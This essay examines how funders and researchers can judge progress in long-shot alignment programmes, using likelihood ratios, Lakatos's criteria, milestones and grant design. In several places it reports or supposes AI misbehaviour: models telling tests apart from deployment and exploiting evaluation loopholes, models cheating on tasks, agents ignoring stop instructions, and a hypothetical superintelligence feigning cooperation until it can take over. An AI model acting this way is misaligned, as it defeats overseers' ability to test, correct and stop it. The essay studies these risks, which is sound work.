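# Intermediate milestones and signals of progress in long-shot alignment research

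## Why long-shot alignment research needs signals before its final result

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), as quoted by ASIS, an association for security professionals, defines a system as misaligned when its goals conflict with what developers, users or society at large intend. Misalignment raises the chance that an AI system will operate beyond anyone's control. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is, and some find it implausible.

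Much alignment research produces results quickly. For example, a team might train a model to flatter its users less, measure how often it still does so, and publish the figure. Other researchers pursue goals that may take many years and may never be reached, such as a mathematical theory of trustworthy agents. A long-shot programme has a low chance of reaching its final goal, but reaching it would matter greatly. The chance is low because the researchers have to solve the problem, they have to do so before the systems that need the solution arrive, and the solution has to fit the way people then build AI. If each of these three conditions had an independent one-in-three chance of being met, the programme would have a one-in-27 chance of success.

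Four such programmes come up again and again in arguments about progress.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, spent many years looking for the mathematics of reasoning and decision-making that a trustworthy advanced agent would need. In a typical project from 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues tried to formalise reasoning under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts one has not had time to work out. Outside experts have reviewed MIRI's work for a funder, and MIRI later kept much of its research private.

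The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, also works mostly on theory, but its theory is about trained neural networks. Its first large problem was how to get a model to report what it internally represents as true ("eliciting latent knowledge"). It has since looked for ways to estimate from a network's internals how often the network will fail.

Interpretability researchers try to find the internal computations behind a trained network's behaviour. Their most ambitious goal is to explain enough of a network to rule out dangerous plans inside it. As an example of the present scale of this work, a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how a language model worked backwards to a false line of reasoning, and checked this account by intervening on the steps.

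In AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so the judge can pick the true answer to a question they couldn't answer alone.

### Why the final test comes late

Long-shot alignment programmes aim at AI systems more capable than the ones their researchers can experiment on. Some aim at superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Researchers can't test a theory of superintelligent agents on a real one until somebody builds it.

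Waiting for the final result is also risky because a mistake at that point may be hard to recover from. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). When a bug or a shortcut spoils capabilities research, which aims to make AI more able, the training run fails and the team starts again. When the flaw is in a safety case, the argument that a system will not behave catastrophically, the team might not get a second attempt, or the mistake might do serious harm.

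The most direct experiment would be to build a superintelligence, give it a real opportunity to take over the world, and see what it does. Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely run this experiment. He does not think this settles much by itself, because people regularly use empirical knowledge to predict cases that nobody has observed. For example, someone who knows Bob well can hand him a butcher's knife and be confident that he will not stab them. The comparison works as long as Bob was not pretending in all their earlier encounters. Carlsmith regards AI systems that subvert their tests as a crucial issue, and he grants that each new level of capability can bring new problems, though he expects empirical research to help with both.

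The worry about subverted tests already applies to systems in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real-world deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A research programme therefore cannot simply rely on tests of current models to judge its ideas, even where those ideas apply to them.

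People disagree about how far this sets alignment apart from other fields. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* accepts that safety research is harder to verify, since nobody can safely try its techniques on a superintelligence, but argues overall against treating the field as drastically different from others. One reader of Carlsmith's essay was more pessimistic, arguing that progress in capabilities eventually shows up in something as objective as revenue, whereas alignment has to rely on human judgement, which may be wrong. Both sides accept that evidence about a long-shot programme has to come from earlier and smaller observations than its final test. Such an observation is a signal of progress if it is more likely when the programme is on track than when it is not.

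### Three ways of checking research, or one scale

The progress a programme can show before its final result depends on how people can check its work, and Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds on that basis. He asks whether AI systems could take over alignment research, but his categories apply equally well to human researchers because his evidence is their track record.

He calls one kind "number go up", where researchers have a crisp metric and check whether it improved. The standard example is a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts internet text. Some alignment work is like this, such as attempts to lower the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks.

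Carlsmith uses "normal science" to describe fields like physics and biology, and he includes mathematics. No single number settles whether an experiment was worth doing or what its result means. But scientists can test new predictions against the phenomenon, and mathematicians can check proofs. Carlsmith thinks these two methods explain why such fields have made clear progress with a lot of consensus. He places a great deal of alignment research in this category, including the 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that language models became notably misaligned after fine-tuning (further training) on insecure computer code. Experimenters on AI have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can read and alter any part of the system they study, at the speed of a computer.

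Conceptual research can use neither method. People judge an argument by thinking about it and debating it, and they don't later get an answer that shows whether they were right. Philosophy and futurism are the central cases, and disagreement in both is widespread and persistent. Three of the four programmes above are on Carlsmith's list of conceptual alignment research: the original debate proposal, ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge and Garrabrant's paper on logical uncertainty. The fourth, Lindsey's interpretability study, is on his list of normal science. To show how weak this kind of checking is, Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky's remark that people in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the field, spent ten years arguing over whether to believe Yudkowsky or Christiano, two honest humans, and could not work out who was right.

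The label "conceptual" describes how people can check a piece of work when they need to, not how much original thought went into it. Einstein's relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it made predictions and came with mathematics, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research. Work can also stop being conceptual, as some early ideas about debate and deceptive models did once AI systems became good enough for experiments. Mathematics makes only part of a paper easy to check. Any competent reader can check the proof in a paper about idealised agents, but no proof can show whether the paper's definitions capture what people care about in real ones. Carlsmith's impression is that the definitions are often the main contribution of such papers.

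Another reader of the essay replied that the three kinds are a distraction and that what matters is a single scale of how easy progress is to verify. The reader argued that sciences correct themselves when people who work out the answer early, from hints and indirect evidence, go on to collect more direct evidence until the doubters have to give in, as happened with plate tectonics. Where no such evidence exists, bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them rise through institutions and hire others who think alike. Carlsmith accepted the scale but wanted to keep track of what makes work easier to verify, which he takes to be, above all, experiments and formal methods.

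A further objection makes the borders between Carlsmith's kinds of research look even blurrier. The critic had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, one of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. To resolve the conflict, someone has to notice that one experiment rests on a wrong assumption and does not measure what its designers thought, which is conceptual work within ordinary biology. Carlsmith answered that scientists can test this suggestion once somebody has made it. The critic did not think this was enough, because others can usually verify a reviewer's claim that a paper is missing something, but not a claim that nothing is missing.

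The scale seems better for judging whole programmes, because one programme usually has parts at both ends. A theorem in agent theory lies near the easy end, while the claim that the theorem is relevant to real AI systems lies near the hard end. Work at the easy end also tends to be legible, meaning that someone outside the programme can check it without years of shared context. But a result that a specialist can confirm in an afternoon may take an outsider years to follow.

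### Why funders back work that will probably fail

The usual case for funding long shots rests on expected value, the worth of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Holden Karnofsky made that case in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving" for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he co-founded, now called Coefficient Giving. He compared a $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with one of the same size that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, he regarded them as equally promising. On this reasoning, Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail. Karnofsky also suspected that a few enormous successes account for a large share of the good philanthropy does.

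Karnofsky's historical evidence includes the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, now commonly credited with setting off the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research behind the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that survivorship bias might affect such examples, since failed bets are harder to find. The cases show that a long shot can pay off hugely, but they give little evidence of how often that happens, which the expected-value argument also depends on.

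Hits-based giving makes it hard to learn from failures. If a well-chosen programme has a 10% chance of success and a badly chosen one has 1%, they fail 90% and 99% of the time, so a funder who learns only that a programme failed can hardly tell which kind it was. Funding more programmes helps, but slowly, since ten well-chosen programmes with independent chances will still all fail about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). In the third year of a twenty-year programme, the funder learns practically nothing from the lack of a final result, because neither a good programme nor a hopeless one would be expected to have one yet.

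The funder's current policy partly responds to this. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* page keeps Karnofsky's example, and the foundation still does not ask for strong prior evidence. But it tries to fund only grantees with "clear goals and legible outputs", and it turns down projects when its staff are unsure what success would look like. Staff forecast the odds of success for their grants and track those forecasts over time. The foundation also warns that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to prefer the safer grant. It lists its funding for gene-drive technology against malaria among the bets that have not yet succeeded, since that funding has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives. Many long-shot programmes are in that position for most of their existence, and funders have to decide whether the progress justifies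 another grant.

### Who has to decide before the result is in

When a grant comes up for renewal, the funder can continue it, shrink it or move the money elsewhere. The funder knows less about the work than the grantee, who has a stake in the decision. Karnofsky's remedy in 2016 relied more on people than on documents. He thought staff should either study a field in depth themselves or build high-trust relationships with someone who has. He also feared that staff would avoid grants that were hard to justify in public, so he had different people write the public explanation after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

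A researcher choosing next year's problem needs to know which lines of attack are still making progress and which have stalled. Researchers know their own programme best, and they can use evidence that outsiders cannot check, such as the sense that an old confusion has cleared up. But they have also spent years on the work and would like it to have been worthwhile, so they have reason to want some evidence that does not depend on their own judgement.

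Newcomers choosing a programme to join depend on legible signals more than anyone else, because they are staking several years of their careers without the context that established researchers share. Following the experts helps little when the experts disagree, as Yudkowsky and Christiano did. To newcomers, a programme that is advancing without producing such signals is hard to tell apart from one that has stopped.

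## When a result is evidence of progress

Some signals of progress are much stronger than others, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong each one is. For a theorem, it is the probability that the team would prove it if the programme is on track, divided by the probability that the team would prove it if the programme is not. If the ratio is 1, the theorem is no evidence either way, however hard the proof was. If the ratio is below 1, the theorem is evidence that the programme is not on track.

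A programme is "on track" if it would reach its final goal in time to be useful, given continued funding. Say a funder puts the chance of that at 5%. She thinks the programme has a 60% chance of proving a certain kind of theorem within the grant period if it is on track and a 30% chance if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. Out of 1,000 such programmes, 50 would be on track, and 30 of those would prove the theorem. Of the other 950, 285 would also prove it. So 30 of the 315 programmes that prove the theorem would be on track, and seeing the theorem should raise her estimate from 5% to about 9.5%.

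Failing to prove the theorem is also evidence about whether a programme is on track. Of the 685 programmes that don't prove it, 20 (2.9%) are on track. Anyone who would be encouraged by a proof has to be somewhat discouraged if the grant period ends without one.

A second theorem of the same kind raises the estimate to about 17% if the two are independent, meaning that the first doesn't make the second more likely once we know whether the programme is on track. At that rate, it takes five theorems to get past 50%. But independence is a strong assumption for two results from the same people. Suppose any competent team would have produced both. Then the funder learns from the first theorem that the team is competent, and learns little more from the second. If, given the first theorem, the second has a 90% chance in an on-track programme and an 88% chance in one that is off track, her estimate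 rises only from 9.5% to 9.7%. A long list of publications may therefore provide little more evidence than the first item on it.

The 60% and 30% are judgements, and another funder might choose different ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* gives a version of this rule that labels each person's likelihoods as their own wherever people disagree. Some statisticians, called likelihoodists, only accept ratios that are completely objective, and nobody has those for a theorem in agent theory. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a different objection. In *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), she argues that likelihood ratios are only comparative, so learning that one hypothesis is less likely than another, given the data, doesn't tell her that she has evidence against either.

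That objection is much weaker here, because "on track" and "not on track" cover all the possibilities and the funder starts from a prior. But it does show that the "not on track" group is mixed. The 30% is an average over brilliant teams working on irrelevant problems, which might prove the theorem as often as on-track teams, and weak teams, which would hardly ever prove it.

### Output, effort and promise

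Vieland (2016) reserves the word "data" for what somebody observes and "evidence" for a relation between data and hypotheses. In her terms, a research programme's papers, theorems and code are data. They become evidence of progress once somebody can explain why they would have been less likely if the programme were making no progress.

Effort is an even weaker guide to progress, since people can work equally hard on good and bad ideas. It mostly helps in deciding what results to expect. Failing to prove a theorem after one person-year means less than failing after fifty. *How hard a problem is alignment?* uses effort in roughly this way, by estimating how much work has gone into alignment and comparing the field's progress with progress on other problems at a similar stage. How reliable the comparison is depends on which other problems are chosen.

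A programme's promise combines the funder's initial estimate of its chance of success, 5% in the example, with how much success would matter. If she also treats that promise as a sign that the programme is advancing, she counts it twice.

### Ability, progress on the agenda and relevance

A proof of a conjecture that the team itself posed can be strong evidence that the team is capable, decent evidence that it has made progress on the problems it set itself, and no evidence that solving those problems would help make real AI systems safe.

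People praising a research programme often treat evidence of ability or influence as evidence of progress. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the organisation's agent foundations work a "slam dunk at the time", because the team had done a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. If that is right, it is good evidence of ability and influence, but it would be just as true if the ideas turned out to be no use for building a safe system.

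Daniel Dewey separated the questions more sharply in 2017, when he led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety and published his view of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". MIRI's research aimed at a complete and principled description of how an agent should reason and make decisions. It included work on logical uncertainty and on how an agent could reason reliably about agents with far more computing power than itself.

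Dewey first estimated a 25% chance, with a question mark, that descriptions of this kind would apply to advanced AI. His main reason was that he had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anybody predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, seemed to him especially close to MIRI's work. It had not been applicable to real systems either, although two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that it inspired them.

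He then took into account that few AI researchers strongly backed the work, which he judged partly from outside reviews of MIRI papers that Open Philanthropy had organised in 2016. This brought him to about a 20% chance that the research, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI. If the 25% and 20% figures were about the same claim, this small fall would imply a likelihood ratio of three quarters for the lack of support.

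Dewey's last step, from 20% to 10%, came from considering other alignment work rather than from learning anything new about MIRI's research. The 20% assumed that people did relatively little other alignment work. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. If that succeeded, MIRI's theory would have little left to add.

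Both the 20% and the 10% are conditional on the research reaching a high level of maturity. A new theorem would make maturity more likely, but Dewey had already assumed maturity. MIRI could have proved everything on its list without changing his 10%, unless some of the theorems were also evidence of relevance.

A few kinds of result could have done that. He wrote that attempts to apply an axiomatic description to real AI systems would be very informative and were the most likely way for his credence to rise, so a theorem that helped somebody fix a current system would have moved the 25%. A theorem that won over outside AI researchers would have undone some of the fall to 20%, though he couldn't say how many advocates it would take and thought it would depend on who they were and what drew them to the work. The last figure would have moved if somebody had found serious problems with learning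 from humans, or shown that such learning can't be made reliable without a theory of logical uncertainty. Either finding could have come from people who had never worked on MIRI's agenda.

The team's ability still affected how relevant Dewey thought the research was. He considered MIRI's staff thoughtful, with a good track record in thinking about risks from AI, and they were much more optimistic than he was. He thought there was more than a 1% chance that their views were closer to the truth than his. Further proof of their talent would have added little, because he already rated them so highly.

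Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, disputed the argument from precedent. He replied that AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using, and he preferred to compare MIRI's research with the basic theory of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. This is a fair point about AIXI, because its lack of impact would then be nearly as likely whether or not agent theory is useful. But we remember the theories he chose because they worked, so they are a poor guide to how often such theories succeed.

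Dewey still wanted funders to support enough of this research to keep building evidence about whether it would apply, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

### New predictions and repairs after the fact

In the discussion that followed, Dewey asked which foreseeable failures of AI systems the research would address. MIRI answered that open problems usually don't correspond simply to particular kinds of failure, and that it expected the work to help with many failures in a general way. That may well be true, but it gives an outsider very little to check.

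According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, the philosopher argued that scientists rightly hold on to a "hard core" of claims even when predictions fail, and adjust the auxiliary assumptions around it. Astronomers, for example, kept Newton's mechanics for decades although Mercury's orbit did not fit. Lakatos therefore judged a series of theories rather than a single one. A research programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that neither its predecessors nor its rivals predicted, and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing.

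His favourite cases were Halley's comet and Marxism. Halley used Newton's theory to predict when the comet would return, and it came back on schedule, about seventy-six years after he had observed it. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and explained afterwards why it had happened in Russia. The likelihood ratio helps explain the different verdicts. The comet was very unlikely to appear on schedule if Newton's theory was badly wrong, so its return had a high ratio. Marxists could have given their explanation of the Russian revolution whether or not their theory was right, so it had a ratio near 1.

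This test doesn't obviously work for a programme that makes no empirical predictions, but Lakatos had already faced such a case. Rudolf Carnap wanted to show how observations can partly confirm a scientific theory. His programme was philosophical and mathematical, so Lakatos couldn't fault it for false forecasts and looked instead at what had happened to its original problem. Carnap had split the problem into sub-problems and solved some of them, and the others produced further sub-problems. The programme looked busy and successful to its members, but it had started with the confirmation of scientific theories and ended with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

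Lakatos accepted changing the problem if the new one was more interesting and important. He saw it as a warning sign when a programme's members solved only problems they had created along the way.

An outsider can ask of a theory of agents whether anybody would have cared about its problem before the programme existed. Logical uncertainty passes this test, since any reasoner with limited time has to guess at facts it can't work out. A problem that exists only because of a recent paper's formalism is more doubtful, although solving it might still be a necessary step. Similarly, Carnap's examples with coloured balls could be the sensible place to start on a theory of confirmation. Checking proofs can't settle whether he had lost his way or was laying foundations, because that is a conceptual question.

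Agent theory may also be more testable than its defenders allow. In a discussion of *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, one participant held that behavioural tests can't definitely rule out that an AI system is cooperating only until it is strong enough not to. Another agreed that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, but thought that many agent foundations researchers wrongly conclude from this that they can learn almost nothing from experiments on current systems. The second position fits the likelihood account better, because a test can be informative without ruling anything out, as long as one outcome is somewhat more likely if the theory is right. The experiment Dewey wanted, applying an axiomatic description to a present-day system, could be such a test.

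### Writing down what to expect

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether predicting a new fact supports a theory more than explaining a known one. William Whewell thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. Keynes thought the advantage of prediction was imaginary, because people who commit to a theory beforehand usually have other grounds for it, and the theory's support comes from those grounds.

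The best argument for giving successful predictions extra weight as evidence is a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). One person watches 99 coin flips, lists the results, and predicts heads for the next. Another lists all 100 results before the first flip, including heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. The two lists are identical, but we trust the second person much more about flip 100. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is one in 2 to the power of 99, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method.

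In Marc Lange's version of the coin example, the 99 flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. The person who predicted them and the person who saw them first then seem equally believable about the next flip, since anybody can see the pattern. Prediction therefore matters most when the pattern isn't obvious and a story could fit almost any outcome, as is often the case in research on the nature of agency.

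Another argument for prediction, from Peter Lipton, is that people who already know the data may bend a theory to fit it without noticing. According to the survey *State of the field*, most philosophers who favour prediction now accept that known facts also give a theory some support. Lakatos and his followers thought they gave none. Some philosophers still think that predictions and known facts support a theory about equally.

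A funder can leave that dispute open, because she has a more practical reason to write down her expectations. She needs to know how likely the result was before it happened. Once she has seen it, its probability is 1 on every hypothesis, so it can't change her estimate. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. The usual solution is to use the probabilities she would have had without knowing the result, but hindsight makes those hard to recover. The economists DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt proposed collecting forecasts from researchers before a study begins in *Predict science to improve science* (2019). Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes the platform they launched for social science. The forecasts are especially useful for null results, which journals rarely publish, because they can show that experts expected an effect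 and that finding none was a surprise.

Some alignment researchers have tried this on a small scale. They studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where it was always near the top-right corner, and wanted to know what the network would do with cheese elsewhere and how it made its choices internally. The team was working from shard theory, the idea that agents have several goals that become active in different contexts. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, TurnTrout explained that each member had recorded predictions throughout the project to limit hindsight bias and to notice when a result surprised them, and invited readers to record their own before seeing the results.

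TurnTrout later thought that the team had found the "shards" it was looking for, and said that how much credit the theory deserved would depend on the recorded predictions. The readers' forecasts matter too. One reader guessed that the network would still head for the top right but turn aside for nearby cheese, and called this the simplest algorithm. If someone with no stake in shard theory can predict a result just as well, the likelihood ratio is near 1 and the result is little evidence for the theory.

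In a 2025 forum thread, alignment researchers were asked what progress they expected that year and what results would convince them that the field was on track to align AGI (artificial general intelligence). One detailed answer mostly listed things the writer wanted to see, such as more tests of AI agents in simulated environments. But researchers would probably produce more tests whether or not the field made progress that year. The writer's conditions for feeling "on target" were more useful. The main one was that existing results should hold up on new, more powerful models before those models are released. This could fail, and is more likely to fail if present methods only work on weak systems.

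Even this answer was not enough for the calculation, because the writer gave no probabilities and did not say how often the results would appear if the field were not on track. But it did start an argument about what the tests would measure. The writer also wanted testers to fine-tune models to bring out hidden abilities. Another participant objected that with enough fine-tuning a model might do well on any test of, say, virology knowledge. The reply was that this is the right test if the worry is that thieves could fine-tune stolen weights in the same way. That argument is much easier to have before the scores come in, when nobody has a result to defend.

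### Surprises and clean failures

A result can have a high likelihood ratio even if nobody predicted it. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, judged that the environmental explanation of group differences in IQ was a degenerating programme compared with the hereditary one. Thirteen years later James Flynn published evidence of large IQ gains between generations. Heredity could not explain them, because the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers. The gains were far more likely on the environmental account, so they were strong evidence for it, although its supporters had not been looking for them. Urbach's verdict is also a warning to funders, because a reasonable judgement that a programme is degenerating can be overturned within one career.

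Surprising results need more care than predicted ones, because a team may have had many chances to find one. Leslie Kish described a study that compared a large number of infant training experiences with later personality traits and found several high correlations. With that many comparisons, some would probably have turned up by chance. Similarly, if a research team tries 20 ideas, each with a 5% chance of producing something impressive by luck, it has a 64% chance of at least one lucky success. Someone who hears only about the success will greatly overrate it, so a funder should ask what else the team tried.

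Some failures also have likelihood ratios close to 1. Copernicus's theory implies that the nearer stars should shift slightly against the farther ones as the Earth moves. Astronomers first detected this shift in 1838, nearly three centuries after he published the theory. Earlier instruments were too crude to show it, so not seeing it was hardly evidence that the Earth stood still. Similarly, a young theory may fail to explain a large language model only because nobody yet has the tools to apply it.

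A failure that definitely rules out an approach can help a team decide where to spend its time while making the programme as a whole less likely to succeed. Suppose a team has three approaches to a problem, each with a 20% chance of working, and at most one of them can work. The programme has a 60% chance overall. If somebody rules out one approach, the other two rise to 25% each, but the programme's overall chance drops to 50%.

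The failure can still be good news if establishing it took real understanding. Suppose the team had a 60% chance of decisively refuting a wrong approach if one of its other approaches is right, because its concepts are then sharp enough, and only a 30% chance if all its approaches are wrong. Ruling out the approach then raises the programme's overall chance of success from 60% to about 67%. Quietly dropping an approach after two years doesn't provide the same evidence of progress.

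Lakatos's own example of a clean failure is the conjecture that, for every polyhedron, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. In Lakatos's dialogue, a student wants to scrap the conjecture at once. The teacher keeps the proof because it breaks the conjecture into smaller claims, so a counterexample can show which claim is false or that the proof relied on an unstated assumption.

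How the team responds matters as much as the failure itself. A mathematician can save the conjecture by restricting it to polyhedra without holes, but this also excludes some polyhedra with holes that obey the formula. If she adds a restriction whenever a counterexample turns up, she ends up with a tautology, that the formula holds for all the shapes for which it holds.

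## Designing milestones and deciding what a missed one means

A research team can largely avoid being proved wrong by redescribing its aim whenever a result goes against it. Milestones make this harder because the team and the funder agree beforehand on a result to aim for and a way to test whether the team has reached it.

A milestone can include a deadline, a deliverable or a metric, but none of these is enough by itself. "Send us a report by December" combines a deliverable with a deadline, but a team can comply whatever it has found. People can track a metric, such as how often an AI agent obeys an instruction to stop, without setting a target. "By December, the agent stops in 99 of 100 trials that an outside team designs" is a milestone because the agent could fail.

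Some milestones require a team to build something, such as a proof or a piece of software, and reaching one mostly shows that the team can do the work it promised. Others require the team to find out whether an assumption is true, and showing that it is false also meets the milestone. A team that clearly disproves an assumption in the first year has succeeded, even though the result is bad news for the programme. If a funder treats that result as the team's failure, teams will soon stop reporting such results.

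A go/no-go point is a date at which the funder continues, changes or ends the project by criteria set beforehand. It is useful only if the results could change the funder's decision. Suppose a funder will continue at any chance of success above 3%, and no result due by that date could bring her estimate below 4%. She will then continue whatever the results are, so the go/no-go meeting has no effect on her decision.

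### The Heilmeier questions

George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for judging proposed research programmes. DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism* still lists them. The first seven cover what the researchers are trying to do, in words without jargon; how it is done today and what the limits are; what is new in their approach and why they think it will work; who cares and what difference success would make; the risks; the cost; and how long the work will take. The eighth is what mid-term and final "exams" will check for success.

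ARPA-H, the US agency that applies the DARPA model to health, uses a longer list of questions. According to the University of Rochester's *ARPA-H Heilmeier Catechism* (2024), it also asks about access, cost, user experience, and how outsiders might misperceive or misuse the programme.

A final test is hard to design for long-shot alignment research because nobody can safely run the real one. A test at the end of a grant has to use whatever AI systems exist by then, and someone has to argue separately that the result will hold for more capable systems. A mid-term test is easier to design, and it is probably more useful because the funder can still act on the result.

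The usual advice is to start with the assumption most likely to fail, though Heilmeier's list doesn't specify which risk to examine first. Astro Teller, who runs Alphabet's research lab X, illustrates this advice with a project to get a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. Building the pedestal first produces visible progress but teaches nothing, because everyone already knows how to build pedestals.

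Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a project depends on two independent assumptions that each take a year to test, and one has a 60% chance of being false while the other has a 10% chance. A team that starts with the doubtful one expects to spend 1.4 years on testing (1 + 0.4 × 1), compared with 1.9 years if it starts with the safer one. The length of each test matters too. If the doubtful assumption takes eight years to test, starting with the safer one is slightly faster on average, at 8.2 years compared with 8.4.

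### An imagined five-year grant

Four theorists might seek $6 million over five years to find a way to tell, before anyone deploys an AI agent, whether it will stop when people tell it to. Developers now train agents to obey such instructions and then test them, but the tests can't cover every situation. The theorists would try to work out mathematically when training leaves an agent with more to gain from continuing than from stopping. Developers could use the results to decide which agents to release.

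The team's definition of "accepts correction" may not match what people mean by it, the main theorem may be false or too hard to prove, or the theory may arrive too late. The riskiest assumption is probably that real trained agents resemble the agents in the theory. The same kind of doubt limited Daniel Dewey's estimate for MIRI's research to 25% before he made any other deduction.

A theorist would naturally define, then prove, then apply, which would leave that assumption untested until about the fifth year. In the plan below, the team instead tries a crude draft of the theory on small agents before proving anything. The percentages are the funder's invented estimates of the chance that the team will reach each milestone, first if the programme is on track and then if it isn't.

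| Month | Milestone | On track | Not on track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | The draft definition agrees with a panel of outside researchers on at least 16 of 20 written cases that the team has not seen | 80% | 50% |
| 15 | The team forecasts which of 20 small trained agents will ignore a stop instruction, and does better than forecasters who have the same data but not the theory | 60% | 20% |
| 18 | Go/no-go point | | |
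| 36 | The team proves the main theorem for agents with limited computing time, and two outside mathematicians confirm the proof | 70% | 35% |
| 38 | Go/no-go point | | |
| 60 | Final exam: on AI agents then in use, the theory picks out failures to stop that the developers' own tests missed | 50% | 5% |

Suppose the funder starts at 5% and treats the results as independent, which is a generous assumption for two results from one team. Her estimate rises to about 20% if the team reaches both early milestones and falls to about 1% if it misses both. If the team reaches only the forecasting milestone, her estimate is about 6%, and if it reaches only the definition milestone, about 4%.

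She can therefore write her rule for month 18 before the grant begins. At 5% or more, she continues the project, and between 2% and 5%, she gives the team six months to rework the theory and try the forecasts again. Below 2%, she ends the project and pays the researchers for a year while they find something else.

The order also affects how she should treat the proof. If the team reaches both early milestones but misses the theorem in month 36, her estimate falls from 20% to about 10%, still twice what it was when she made the grant. Ending the project at that point would give too much weight to the most visible milestone.

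A draft theory may forecast badly because it is unfinished, so the funder gives an on-track programme only a 60% chance of reaching the month 15 milestone. She could insist on a finished theory first, but she would then have spent most of the money before learning whether the theory applied to real agents at all.

### How strict should a funder be?

The economist Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) models a worker who can use a known method, try a new one or shirk in each of two periods. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but an early success would show that it's better than the old one. The employer can't see what the worker chose and can only pay according to results.

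Suppose the known method succeeds 80% of the time, while a new idea has a 70% chance of always working and a 30% chance of never working. A worker who sticks to the known method expects 1.6 successes over two years. One who tries the new idea expects 0.7 in the first year. In the second year she repeats the idea if it worked and goes back to the known method if it didn't, which adds 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. Her total is 1.64, so trying the new idea is slightly better.

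If the employer fires anyone who fails in the first year, the explorer's total drops to 1.4 and the cautious worker's to 1.44, so caution becomes the better choice. Manso showed that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure, and may even reward it, while paying well for long-run success. The late reward is needed because tolerance alone would also benefit shirkers, who are unlikely to succeed later.

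Long-shot alignment research fits two parts of this model badly. The first is the requirement that the employer can recognise long-run success, which in alignment may take decades or be impossible to confirm. So the funder has to tie the late reward to some stand-in for success, and the researcher may then aim at the stand-in.

The other is the time left. The explorer in the example gains only because she has a second year to use what she learned. With only one year left, the known method does better, 80% to 70%. A funder who expects very capable AI soon has less reason to wait for slow starters, unless she thinks the known methods can't reach the final goal at all. In that case exploring is the only option with any chance, however little time is left.

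Manso, Pierre Azoulay and Joshua Graff Zivin looked for the effect in real laboratories. In the 1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, appointed biomedical scientists for five years at a time, left them free to change direction, and phased out its support over two years if it didn't renew their appointments. According to MIT News, grants from the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran for three to five years, had more specific aims, and stopped at once if not renewed.

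The researchers tracked the work of 73 life scientists whom HHMI appointed in 1993, 1994 and 1995 through 2006. They compared this group with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes and 92 holders of the NIH's MERIT award, which goes to highly promising projects. To make the comparison fairer, they gave more weight to the prize-winners who most resembled the HHMI group before the appointments, and looked at how each scientist's output changed.

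"Incentives and Creativity" estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% relative to a comparison group of early-career prize-winners, and the number of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had written before the appointment. The extra flops are evidence against the simplest rival explanation, that HHMI just picked people who were about to do well, since such people would not be expected to fail more often too.

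The study still can't isolate the effect of tolerance, because the appointments weren't random and HHMI scientists also got money, prestige and freedom. They already had excellent records, in a field where other scientists usually notice a good result within a few years. In alignment, high citation counts are weak evidence of relevance. The study gives a funder some reason to support proven researchers for longer and more patiently, but it doesn't help her decide whether an unproven agenda deserves a sixth year.

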